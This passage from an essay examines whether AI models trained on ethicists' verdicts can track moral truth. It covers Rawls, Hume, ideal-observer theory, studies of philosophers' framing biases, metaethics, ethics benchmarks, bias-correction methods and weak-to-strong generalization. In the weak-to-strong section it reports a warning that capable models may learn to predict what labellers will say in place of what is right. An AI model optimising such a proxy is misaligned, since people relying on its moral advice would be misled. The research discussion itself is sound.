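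| The judge feels certain | Fail wherever an ethicist gives a score like 0.6 |
| Competent judges at other times and places give the same verdict on similar cases | Fail on the files that divide the panel |
| The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles | Doubtful, because ethicists train in doing exactly that |

The method would have to exclude a file that splits the panel six to four, because Rawls sees no reason to trust a judgment that competent people dispute. Most of the remaining files are easy, so the method could handle hard ones only by generalizing from these, as MedEthEx did. The last requirement, that judges not consciously apply principles, prevents another circular argument. If the ethicists score files by consciously applying a principle of respect for autonomy, the model will give autonomy a large weight, but that weight won't be independent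 evidence for the principle. The requirement still seems odd for a profession that teaches people to apply principles.

### Principles that reproduce the verdicts

Rawls calls the next step explication. It means finding principles that would lead any competent person who applied them intelligently to the same verdicts as the competent judges, "case by case". Here Rawls closely anticipated predictive models. He expected that, with many judges and a wide variety of cases, "individual predilections will tend to be canceled out", as happens when judgments are averaged. Like the formulas that Dawes called paramorphic, an explication has to yield the judges' verdicts but doesn't have to describe how they think.

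A large neural network would not meet Rawls's requirements, however accurate it was. He wants principles that an average competent person can understand in ordinary language, and he wants few of them, because having a separate principle for each case gains nothing. The four conditions that MedEthEx found come much closer.

Even principles that matched every verdict would not count as justified on that ground alone. Rawls sets four tests:

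1. The principles reproduce the considered judgments of competent judges.
2. Competent judges come to accept the principles after open discussion, when each has compared them with her own judgments.
3. The principles settle existing disputes and difficult new cases in a way that nearly all competent judges find acceptable.
4. When a principle conflicts with some of the judges' verdicts, the judges decide on reflection that those verdicts were mistaken, and keep the principle.

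Training a model addresses only the first of these and works against the fourth, because it treats every label as correct. Rawls allows that a verdict may be wrong. He gives the example of blaming others for characteristics they could not have avoided. People who do this often withdraw the blame when someone points out that it conflicts with a rule they accept.

The hospital could do something similar. If its engineers discovered that the model subtracts 0.1 from the score of any disabled patient, whatever the prognosis, they could state this as a principle and ask the ethicists whether they accept it. If the ethicists rejected it, they would have a reason to revise the verdicts that produced it. Testing the model on held-back files would not have given them that reason.

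All four tests still rely on the same kind of people, so a bias that survives discussion and reflection would pass them. Rawls expected some critics to call a principle unjustified even after it passed, and he thought they were asking too much, since people justify their rules for weighing evidence in much the same way, by checking which rules hold up against the judgments of careful investigators. This is a fair reply to someone who demands certainty. But a dispute between two moral principles can't be settled the way a dispute between two rules for weighing evidence can, by seeing which one better predicts tomorrow's weather, a result both sides will accept.

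### Hume's true judges and the ideal observer

David Hume faced a similar problem about art in the eighteenth century. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, he held that beauty exists in the mind and not in things, yet he thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. He took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense and delicate perception, are practised, have compared many works and are free from prejudice. He was writing about critics, but he saw moral and aesthetic value as closely connected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains.

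Hume illustrates delicate perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. Then someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume says the men's taste would have been just as fine if the barrel had stayed full, but harder to prove. There is no similar way to check the judgments of the hospital's ethicists.

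Hume uses a general rule in place of the key. A critic who misses the beauty of one passage may still feel it in simpler examples. Someone can use those examples to get him to accept a principle, then show him that it covers the passage he missed. The same approach can challenge an ethicist who respects an able-bodied patient's casual remarks but ignores a disabled patient's, since she must find a relevant difference between the two cases or change one of her verdicts. It doesn't work on an ethicist who ignores everybody's casual remarks.

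Hume also warns that some moral agreement is only agreement about words. Writers in every age praise prudence, because the word already implies praise. But Homer's prudent Ulysses lies even when he doesn't need to, while his son, in Fénelon's much later French epic, risks his life to avoid lying. Ethicists who all endorse "respect for autonomy" could differ as much about what it requires. Their verdicts on particular case files are better evidence of agreement, because "stop treatment" means the same thing to each of them.

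Hume gave the most weight to agreement that lasted. Readers in Athens and Rome admired Homer, and readers in Paris and London still did two thousand years later, so local fashion cannot explain his reputation. Hume did not expect agreement on everything. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty without being at fault at either age, and he thought no standard could settle such cases. He also thought true judges were hard to recognise, though he considered it a question of fact who they are. His own essay illustrates the difficulty, since he requires judges to be free from prejudice but dismisses the Quran as "wild and absurd".

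In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth replaced real judges with an imaginary "ideal observer." This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine what everyone involved would experience, has no personal stake or special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. On theories of this kind, an action is right if the observer would approve of it.

*On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) argues, against critics who say nobody can know how an all-knowing ideal observer would react, that people can predict its reactions without sharing its point of view, just as they can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. They can do this by learning the relevant facts, allowing for their biases and studying people of admirable character. One example is Dorothy Day, who founded a house for homeless people in New York in 1933. If someone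 as well informed and compassionate as Day treated homeless people's suffering as important, an ideal observer probably would too, unless someone can explain why knowing more would have changed her mind.

On this account, predicting the right judge's verdicts is a sensible way to do ethics. But the hospital's labels come from ten ethicists, and a model trained on them predicts what an ideal observer would judge only to the extent that the ethicists would keep their verdicts if they were fully informed and completely impartial.

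Agreement among impartial people can also be explained without assuming that they are right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Hume used an impartial viewpoint mainly to explain why people's moral judgments agree, while later philosophers used similar viewpoints to justify moral principles. People's own interests cause much of their disagreement, so they will agree more often when they set those interests aside. Showing that their shared judgments are true requires a further argument.

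### The argument from agreement

That argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Each expert is more likely to be right than wrong about cases of this kind.
2. The experts' errors are independent, so one expert's mistake does not make the others likelier to make it.
3. Nobody chose the experts for holding the view in question.
4. The experts agree on a verdict.
5. Therefore the verdict is probably right.

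Agreement supports a verdict to the extent that the agreement would have been less likely if the verdict were wrong. Suppose each of the ten ethicists is right in 70 per cent of such cases, independently of the others, and that "stop" and "continue" are equally likely to be right before anyone answers. If all ten answer "stop", the calculation used earlier for weighted votes gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 that "stop" is right.

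If each ethicist were right only half the time, the same unanimous answer would leave the odds even. If each were right 40 per cent of the time, that answer would make the odds about 58 to 1 against stopping. As with Condorcet's theorem, the conclusion depends on whether the premises hold.

The argument does not apply where experts disagree. Scientists treat expert consensus as a sign of convergence on the truth, and Greene and colleagues suggest that the lack of consensus on questions of value could mean that objective knowledge of them is not available. Philosophers largely agree on some practical questions, such as first-trimester abortion, but divide almost evenly on others, such as eating meat. At most, then, the argument supports their verdicts on the questions where they agree.

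### Whether ethicists are reliable

Peter Singer argued in his 1972 article *Moral Experts* that moral philosophers should reach sound moral answers more often than other people. In his view, they should make fewer mistakes in reasoning because they understand moral concepts and arguments, and their job gives them time to collect facts and think.

David Archard disagreed in 2011, though he rejected some popular objections, including that philosophers disagree too much to be experts. He argued that philosophers ultimately base their moral theories on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and live by. Philosophers may be better at working out what that morality implies, but they have no special knowledge of the starting points.

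Julia Driver defends the possibility of moral experts, but she distinguishes between judging well, acting well and analysing moral questions well. A doctorate in ethics is mainly evidence of skill in analysis. The hospital wants good judgment, and it is an open question how often people who analyse well also judge well.

Psychologists have tested ethicists' judgment by checking whether irrelevant factors affect it. Many such factors affect ordinary people's judgment, and philosophers have often replied that experts would resist them. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, describes the analogy behind this reply, which is that ordinary people's mistakes in mathematics or physics give nobody a reason to doubt mathematicians or physicists. According to Tobia and colleagues, the reply works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less likely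 to be swayed by irrelevant factors.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order in which people read moral cases. The order changed philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and it also influenced which general principles the philosophers later endorsed.

Critics could still say that the philosophers had answered too quickly or were not specialists. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), therefore tested whether reflection and specialist expertise would help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem, one about switching the vehicle to another track and one about pushing or dropping someone into its path. Among philosophy professors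 who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent gave both actions the same rating when they read the switch case first, and 56 per cent did so when they read it second, so the order determined whether at least 30 per cent of them rated the actions equally.

Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. The outcomes were the same for all participants, but some read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die. The table shows how many chose the gamble in the first such case they saw.

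| | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

At least 47 per cent of the philosophers would thus have chosen differently if they had read the other wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long, but order and wording affected them just as much. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who already knew the cases, claimed expertise on them or reported stable opinions about them. This time, however, the order of the cases did not noticeably change philosophers' support for general principles.

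*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople, with more mixed results. In one case, a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and toward a fisherman. Some participants read that this would save the five, others that it would kill the fisherman. The wording clearly affected laypeople but not philosophers. The disease case affected both groups. Another bias, which Tobia and colleagues had reported in philosophers, appeared in neither group. Across all five cases, the effects were somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance.

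The advantage on the shark case is also fragile. In the discussion below their article, Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that the effect on laypeople would no longer be statistically significant after a correction for testing several effects at once. They think the evidence could at best support a piecemeal defence of expertise, in which experiments, rather than reflection alone, show which distortions philosophers resist and in which circumstances.

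These studies do not show that ethicists are usually wrong. They used short puzzles on which thoughtful people are often torn, whereas a hospital's ethicists read longer files about less contrived choices. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite studies in which philosophers did unusually well on tests of reflection and of evaluating arguments, which supports Singer's point about reasoning. But an ethicist whose judgments stayed the same whatever the order or wording of the puzzles could still be mistaken.

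The hospital can reduce the effects of file order more easily than those of wording. If each ethicist reads the files in a different random order, these effects largely average out. But all ten read the same summary. If it gives the patient "a 75 per cent chance of dying" rather than "a 25 per cent chance of surviving", it may bias all ten in the same direction, and the model will learn that bias as part of their verdict.

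### Blind spots that a profession shares

Training, like wording, can lead independent people to make the same mistake. In 1961 Donald Oken reported that 90 per cent of the doctors he surveyed in Chicago preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In 1979 Dennis Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to doctors at a university hospital, and 97 per cent preferred to tell. Treatment had improved by then, so changed facts may explain some of the reversal. Still, if today's doctors are right about honesty, the agreement of 1961 was mostly a shared error, which arose because the doctors had learned medicine in the same tradition, not because they had copied one another.

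Because such blind spots are possible, even unanimous agreement among experts is limited evidence of moral truth. Suppose the hospital's files are of three kinds. All ten ethicists are right on clear files and wrong on blind-spot files. On open files, each is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The table compares a profession that has few blind spots with one that has many.

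| | Few blind spots | Many blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Clear files | 60% | 45% |
| Open files | 35% | 35% |
| Blind-spot files | 5% | 20% |
| **Files with a unanimous verdict** | **66%** | **66%** |
| **Unanimous verdicts that are right** | **92%** | **70%** |

Both professions are unanimous on 66 per cent of files and split in the same way on the rest, so the hospital could not tell from the verdicts which one it had hired. Consulting a thousand ethicists instead of ten would not help, because ten are already rarely unanimous on the open files, and almost every unanimous verdict comes from a clear file or a blind spot.

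Evidence from outside the profession would help more. If Catholic, Buddhist and secular ethicists, patients, and writers from several centuries all reach the same verdict, a single textbook cannot be the cause. Hume made this point about Homer. Such agreement rules out many narrow biases, though not one that nearly all human beings share, such as a tendency to care less about strangers than about people nearby. Even strong agreement within a pool recruited from one country's university departments offers little support of this kind.

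### The circle in choosing experts

The remaining premise is that nobody chose the experts for their conclusions. Suppose the hospital, worried about reliability, tests 40 candidates on 20 old files and hires the ten who score highest. If the person who wrote the answer key gives great weight to patients' casual remarks, candidates who give them little weight will fail every file in which such a remark decides the answer. The ten who pass will then agree about the man who told his neighbour he never wanted a feeding tube. They would agree whether or not they were right, because the hospital selected them for matching the key, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the opinion of the person who wrote it.

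Sarah McGrath has argued that this difficulty separates controversial moral questions from most other subjects. To find out which of two weather forecasters is better, people can wait and see whether it rains. They have no comparable way to check which of two people is better at answering disputed moral questions. A defender of moral expertise could reply that people can't check their senses without using their senses either. But when two people disagree about the length of a table, they can usually find a tape measure that both of them trust. In a moral dispute, each side is likely to reject whatever standard the other uses to check the answer.

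Choosing moral experts by their credentials still relies on moral judgment, because earlier ethicists award the degrees and make the appointments. Rawls instead selected judges by traits that help people find things out in any subject, such as intelligence and openness to evidence. This avoids choosing judges directly for their moral views. But his list also includes weighing every interest in a case as carefully as one's own, which requires deciding whose interests are involved. A judge of abortion who gives a fetus's interests this care will reach different verdicts from one who thinks a fetus has no interests yet, so excluding either as incompetent means taking a side on abortion.

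The hospital can still do better than choosing at random. It can check whether candidates understand the medicine, contradict themselves or own shares in a company that makes ventilators. It can also reject anyone who approves of torturing patients for fun. That relies on a moral judgment, but one that nearly everyone shares. Because almost everyone answers such easy questions correctly, the answers give the hospital little evidence of how well a candidate will do on the files for which it needs an expert.

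### What a perfect predictor would show

Suppose a model predicted its experts' verdicts without error. What this would show about right and wrong depends on what moral claims are, a question in metaethics on which philosophers hold several rival views. The doctors of 1961 are a useful test of these views. A model that perfectly predicted the majority verdict of those doctors would always answer "do not tell the patient".

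Moral realists hold that moral claims state facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. On this view, the model is exactly as reliable a guide to these facts as the doctors were. Realism's great strength is that it makes sense of the claim that the doctors were wrong in 1961, and not only by the standards of 1979. Realists can also explain why agreement matters. When people from very different traditions think hard and reach the same verdict, this may be because they have noticed the same reasons. It is harder for realists to explain how people detect moral facts, and without an explanation they have little basis for calling any expert reliable.

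Ideal-observer theorists think rightness consists in what an ideal observer would approve. Constructivists hold, more broadly, that right answers are the ones suitable people would reach by a suitable procedure, such as agreeing on rules under fair conditions. Either could say that the 1961 doctors were wrong because they would have changed their minds if they had fully understood what patients wanted to know. Both views explain why information and impartiality improve moral judgment without appealing to moral facts that lie beyond all human responses. A perfect model of the doctors would be a rough guide at best, while a perfect model of the ideal observer would always give the right answer, as long as there is only one. If two fully informed observers could differ, as Hume's readers differ over Ovid and Tacitus, there might be no single right answer to predict.

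For a relativist, moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of some person or group. The model would then be correct about what was right by those doctors' standards. Relativism has an advantage in explaining why sincere, well-informed people go on disagreeing about questions such as eating meat when none of them seems to have overlooked anything. A relativist can also allow that people make moral mistakes. On a more careful version of the view, an action is wrong for you if you would disapprove of it after learning all the facts and reasoning perfectly, so even the doctors could be wrong by their own standards. But a patient with cancer also has standards, and we can't learn what is right by hers from a model of her doctors, however accurate it is.

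Expressivists think that calling an action wrong primarily expresses disapproval, or a decision to avoid such actions, rather than describing anything. On this view, the model predicts the ethicists' attitudes. Expressivism explains why people who sincerely call something wrong usually have some motive not to do it. It also explains how a doctor can know that all ten ethicists favour stopping treatment and still sensibly wonder whether to stop. An early form, emotivism, seemed to imply that people who agree on the facts but not on values can only try to change one another's feelings. Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn argue that people can criticise attitudes as confused, ill-informed or callous, and can call the moral claims they endorse true. Trusting the ethicists then means admiring how they form their attitudes and being prepared to share those attitudes.

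Of these views, only an unsophisticated relativism would let the hospital infer directly from its ethicists' agreement that a decision is right, and even then the hospital would have to add that the ethicists' standards are the ones that apply to the patient.

### Whether agreement makes a verdict right

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because the gods love it. The same question arises about experts and what is right. If respecting a competent patient's refusal of treatment is right, and ethicists agree on it for that reason, their agreement can be evidence that it is right. If it is right because they agree, they cannot all be mistaken. On this second view, doctors' agreement would have made it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from a patient in 1961 and wrong to do so in 1979.

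Hardly anyone thinks actions are right because actual experts approve of them, but some philosophers accept this about ideal experts. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* defends theories in which actions are right because an ideal observer would approve of them, rather than the other way around.

Socrates's question then arises again. If the observer disapproves of deceiving a patient because it harms her, the harm seems to be what makes the deception wrong, and the observer only notices it. If the observer has no such reason, the disapproval looks arbitrary. A defender can answer that the harm is a moral reason precisely because an informed and impartial person would care about it. One could also require the observer to be virtuous, which would rule out callous reactions. According to the article, this needs a separate account of the virtues, and anyone who supplies one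 is again using a moral view to choose a judge.

### Benchmarks for ethics

Developers who measure how ethical a system is often take a position on these questions without meaning to. A benchmark scores a model's answers to a set of test cases by comparing them with an answer key. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a benchmark for ethics presupposes moral realism, because the key has to contain moral facts and its makers must have been able to discover them. Both assumptions are controversial among philosophers, and developers rarely defend either.

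If the assumptions are false, the benchmark measures something else. Under emotivism, it could measure only how well a model matches people's attitudes. If morality is a matter of social convention, it measures how well a model follows the conventions of whoever wrote the key. An error theorist, who thinks that moral claims try to state facts but that no such facts exist, would say an ethics benchmark has nothing to measure. LaCroix and Luccioni consider the reply that a program can learn to recognise unicorns although unicorns don't exist. They answer that this works because people broadly agree about what a unicorn looks like, and because the program learns from real pictures. A key based on conventions would also be usable, but it would no longer have the authority people associate with the word "ethical".

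Their example is a self-driving car that scores well when its choices are compared with the public's answers on Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom such a car should kill. The manufacturer advertises it as more ethical than a competitor's car. The score shows only that the car's choices resemble the average answer of the website's users. To justify the advertisement, the manufacturer would need to show that those users' answers are a good guide to moral facts.

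LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that benchmarking ethics is impossible, and recommend asking instead which values a system follows and whose they are. Their criticism of the advertisement is convincing, but views other than realism also allow for an answer key. Ideal-observer theorists and constructivists believe in right answers too, and an expressivist like Blackburn is willing to call moral claims true. LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design. That may be true of the trolley problem, but it is harder to believe about the case of a competent Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood.

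Any of these philosophers could accept a benchmark score described as a rate of agreement with labels. METHAD, for instance, matched its labels on 75 per cent of unseen cases, and reporting that result requires no theory of moral truth. A developer has to defend the experts' reliability, their independence and how they were chosen before calling the same number a measure of how *ethical* a system is.

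## Attempts to correct or go beyond the experts' judgments

A model that matched every label would also repeat every mistake its experts share. Some researchers therefore use human verdicts, or the reasons behind them, as evidence from which a program might reach better verdicts, rather than as the target.

### Predicting what people would conclude without their mistakes

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who was called at 3 a.m. after a kidney donor died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would receive the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a program that can predict what he would have chosen if he had been informed, clear-headed and impartial, like an ideal observer. They treat this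 prediction only as evidence of what is right, and the surgeon would still decide. If the prediction differed from his choice, he would have a reason to reconsider.

Their method has six steps:

1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Clear up vague or duplicate answers, and add features that ethicists have proposed.
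3. Ask new participants to check the list, and sort the features into relevant, irrelevant and disputed.
4. Show people pairs of patients whose relevant features conflict, and have them choose one patient or flip a coin.
5. Train a model to predict each person's choices from these features.
6. Estimate how the choices would change without ignorance, confusion or bias.

The first five steps produce an ordinary model of people's verdicts, and only the sixth tries to improve on those verdicts. To measure the effect of ignorance, researchers would see how participants' choices change when they are given different amounts of information. To measure the effect of confusion, they would vary the number of features in each description, for example from three to nine. To correct for bias, they would leave out features such as race, then check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike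 still have different chances of getting a kidney. The chances might still differ because a postcode can reveal a patient's race.

The hospital could use the same approach. Suppose the right score for a kind of file is 0.50, but the hospital's ethicists average 0.65 because they share a bias of 0.15 toward continuing. A similar group of ethicists also reads reports on how earlier patients fared, and averages 0.58. The hospital can subtract 0.07 from the scores on such files, which reduces the bias to 0.08. Averaging more verdicts could not have reduced the bias at all. The remaining 0.08 might come from the ethicists' view that casual remarks count for little, which the reports would not change.

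The method can therefore make verdicts more impartial, and it can bring them closer to independent correctness when ignorance or prejudice caused the error. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call their experimental suggestions rough and had not tested all of them.

### Whether the list of distortions is neutral

Someone has to decide which influences on a judgment are mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that their list of such mistakes imposes no outside standard, because people already criticise one another's moral judgments as ignorant, confused or biased. They are right that hardly anyone defends ignorance, but people with different moral views will disagree about what counts as ignorance or bias.

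Suppose two patients are alike except that one has a conviction for a violent crime. When participants don't know about the conviction, they choose each patient half the time. When they know, 75 per cent choose the other patient. If a criminal record is relevant, the participants who didn't know about it lacked relevant information, and the corrected figure is 75 per cent. If it is irrelevant, those who knew were biased by it, and the corrected figure is 50 per cent. We can't tell from the experiment which correction to make, and participants in the kidney surveys disagreed about whether criminal records should count. A model of one surgeon could follow that surgeon's own opinion, but a hospital that wants one policy for all its surgeons has to decide whether criminal records should count.

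Confusion raises a similar problem. A participant might give great weight to a patient's children when she reads nine facts about each patient, but not when she reads three. The extra facts may have confused her, or they may have given her a good reason to weigh the children differently. As Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out, having five children might count for less if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. They admit that it may be hard to tell confusion from this kind of sensitivity to context.

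They also class favouritism toward family and friends as a bias. That is plainly right for a surgeon allocating kidneys, but less clear for the stroke patient's daughter, since many people think she owes her mother more than she owes a stranger.

Even the undisputed features depend on who was surveyed. The vast majority of participants agreed that race, religion and wealth should not influence who gets a kidney. If the researchers had run their surveys in a society where most people thought religion should count, the same method would have led them to list religion as a relevant feature. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that no survey can show which features really should count.

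Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's claim of neutrality holds best when both sides accept that something is a mistake, such as misreading how long a patient has waited. It also holds when a moral disagreement rests on a factual one. The US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall thought that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study that supported his view. People who know the same facts and still disagree need some other way to resolve their disagreement.

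### An advisor that takes its principles from the user

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) let each user supply their own standard instead of choosing one for everybody. Someone who cares about the environment may still throw a cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. The advisor would collect these facts and tell her which bin fits her principles. If she couldn't state any principles, it could ask her about particular cases and work out rules from her answers.

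The advisor would always give advice of the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". If the stroke patient's husband and daughter each consulted it, they could get opposite answers, and each answer could be correct about what that person's principles imply. The advisor would therefore make people's choices more consistent with their principles. It would be impartial only if the user wanted it to be, and Giubilini and Savulescu recognise that it would serve a psychopath as well as a saint.

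Giubilini and Savulescu's solution is to add moral filters, such as a ban on advising anyone to kill or steal, and to consult a pool of moral experts about them. Experts could also write ready-made versions, for instance for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know what that requires in a given case, so the choice of experts matters again. Giubilini and Savulescu defend the filters by comparing them to the basic rules of a liberal society, which enforces respect for life whether or not everyone accepts it. This is a good defence of a ban on advising theft. In a hospital, however, people disagree about whether withdrawing a ventilator counts as killing, so the experts who wrote the filter against killing could settle the stroke patient's case before her family had entered any principles.

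The advisor might also lead people to improve their principles. A utilitarian who learns that she ought to give away most of her income might decide to give more, or conclude that utilitarianism demands too much. Giubilini and Savulescu see this as a strength, because the surprising advice makes her compare her principles with her judgments about cases. But she could also give up a correct principle because it was inconvenient.

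### Finding a bias in order to remove it

These proposals assume that software can identify the values behind people's choices and separate the unwanted ones from the rest. *AllotNet* (Nowak, November 2026) reported a test of this assumption, using a small model of how people share out scarce humanitarian aid. Real people's choices don't come with a record of the values behind them, so Nowak invented a population with eight moral types, each of which gave fixed weights to seven criteria. He also added a tendency to favour one's own group, which was weak overall but concentrated in a minority. A program then simulated 5.6 million questionnaire sessions with these invented people.

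AllotNet contains eight "taste experts", which are lists of weights and not people. For each participant, another part of the model uses information such as language and answering speed to decide how much each list should count. If it gives list A a share of 0.7 and list B a share of 0.3, an option that scores 2 on list A and −1 on list B gets a total of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1, or 1.1. The higher an option's total, the more likely the model thinks the participant is to choose it. (A small correction term handles patterns that the lists miss.)

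The trained model ranked the seven criteria in the planted order and found the own-group effect mainly in one of the eight lists. A setting called clean mode zeroes the weights on group membership and keeps the seven criteria. This has an advantage over hiding group membership from the start, because a model trained without that information may put weight on something associated with it, such as a postcode, and so keep the favouritism.

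The test was easier than predicting real people's choices would be, because the invented people chose by adding up weighted criteria, with some random variation, and AllotNet also adds up weighted criteria. It also had as many lists as there were types. Real people may not decide this way, and nobody has trained AllotNet on their choices. Nowak says the checks show "nothing about human values".

With real data, clean mode could make a model more impartial, but someone would have to decide what to remove. If participants gave priority to refugees, for example, they might be showing favouritism or expressing a considered view about who needs help most. The seven criteria come from established traditions of distributive justice, but Nowak calls dividing a decision into them a normative choice.

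Values can enter a system even when nobody intends it. AllotNet's planner searches for the aid packages that meet the most need per dollar, measuring need as a share of what each household lacks. Meeting half the needs of eight adults therefore counts the same as meeting half the needs of two. But the planner's formula puts the larger household's basic costs at about 3.2 times the smaller one's, so the larger household gets less priority per dollar, although the aid would reach four times as many people. Nowak discloses this effect. Clean mode doesn't remove it, because it comes from the planner's arithmetic rather than anyone's prejudice.

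### Learning more than the teacher knows

A student can sometimes learn the right rule from a teacher who often makes mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested whether language models can do the same. The researchers trained a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on these labels, mistakes included, and compared it with a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels.

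If a small model is right 60 per cent of the time, a large model trained on its labels 75 per cent, and the large model trained on correct labels 90 per cent, then training on the small model's labels has recovered half of the gap between 60 and 90. That was roughly the typical result on language tasks when GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. The recovered share rose to nearly 80 per cent when the training also favoured GPT-4's own confident answers over the small model's labels. The usual explanation is that the large model already has the relevant concepts from its earlier training on text, so the labels only have to indicate which one to use.

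Four of the 22 language tasks came from ETHICS, a collection of everyday moral judgments, and their "correct" labels were also human judgments. A student that beat its teacher on these tasks had come closer to the labellers' view, but the test could not show it going beyond that view. If the teachers were the hospital's ten ethicists, there would be no answer key for measuring the gap.

#### Why the teacher's errors must be unsystematic

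Suppose that treatment should continue if and only if the patient would have wanted it. The hospital has 400 files, and in 100 of them the patient is disabled and would have wanted treatment. The ethicists mislabel 80 files. The table compares what happens if these errors are spread evenly over all the files with what happens if the ethicists wrongly answer "stop" for 80 of those 100 patients.

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors about disabled patients |
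|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 320 | 320 |
| Labels that fit the rule "continue if the patient wanted it" | 320 | 320 |
| Labels that fit the rule "continue if the patient wanted it and is not disabled" | 260 | 380 |
| Files the student gets right after learning the better-fitting rule | 400 | 300 |

The ethicists are equally accurate in both columns. When their errors are spread evenly, the student learns the right rule and gets every file right, but when the errors all concern disabled patients, the wrong rule fits the labels better and the student is less accurate than the ethicists. With yes-or-no labels, the student can recover the right answers only if most labels are right in every group of files it can tell apart. With scores, the errors in each group have to average zero, so the student learns any bias the ethicists share.

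In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur prove that the student's mean squared error is at most the teacher's minus the mean squared difference between their answers. The proof assumes that the student can represent the right answers, and that blending any two rules it can learn gives another rule it can learn. The student therefore gains by failing to fit its teacher's mistakes. In the earlier example of averaging, a single ethicist had an error of 0.0725, and the mean squared difference between the model's scores and the ethicist's was 0.05. Subtracting gives 0.0225, which is exactly the error from the shared bias. That error remained because the model had fitted the bias perfectly.

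A student might still avoid its teachers' shared bias if its earlier training had strongly supported the opposite view, for instance because it included a lot of writing by disabled people about their lives. Training the student to favor its own confident answers would then help. But its confidence comes from whatever text its developers collected, so this replaces the judgment of ten known ethicists with that of millions of mostly unknown writers, who could be right about disability and wrong about something else.

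Burns and colleagues also warn that future models may predict people so well that they imitate human errors. A capable model could learn either "what is right" or "what these ethicists will say" from the hospital's labels. The second concept fits the labels better wherever the ethicists make systematic errors.

### Judging reasons instead of verdicts

Experts who disagree about a verdict may still agree about what a good argument for it has to consider. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, used this idea to build a test of 1,000 moral dilemmas that doesn't specify correct verdicts. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and a second expert reviewed the list. The resulting 23,018 criteria are weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A separate language model checks which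 criteria the tested model's response meets.

For the stroke patient, a hospital could write criteria of this kind that require a response to discuss the daughter's recollection, the husband's wishes and the chance of recovery, but not to reach a particular conclusion. If ethicists from different schools accepted the criteria, intersubjective agreement would improve. Dissenters would also get credit for a well-argued minority view, which would be counted as an error if responses were scored against the majority's label.

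To check that the criteria didn't favour one conclusion, Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. One set of arguments scored 0.53 on average and the other 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with so few dilemmas, the figures are also compatible with a true difference of almost 0.1. The researchers also assigned the first set's conclusions at random. Even if every list of criteria strongly favoured the conclusion its author preferred, those conclusions would fall into the two sets about equally often, and the averages would still be close. A better test would ask each list's author which conclusion they prefer and compare the scores of arguments for and against it.

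The experts' values also affect which considerations appear on the lists and how much weight each one gets. Of the 53 experts, 73.6 per cent were men, 54.7 per cent were from the United States, and another 34 per cent were from the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. A different group might have given more weight to a family's duties to its elders, for example, and a response that ignored those duties would then have scored lower. One type of criterion penalises advice that is illegal, so the law can also affect the score.

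#### When models write the criteria

The AI models that Chiu and colleagues tested missed many of the experts' criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that this was partly because of how the models were tested. The experts had tried to list every consideration that might matter, but a person answering a question has no reason to mention them all. Even the experts' own strong arguments had scored little more than half of the maximum. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked the models to write the criteria themselves, as the experts had.

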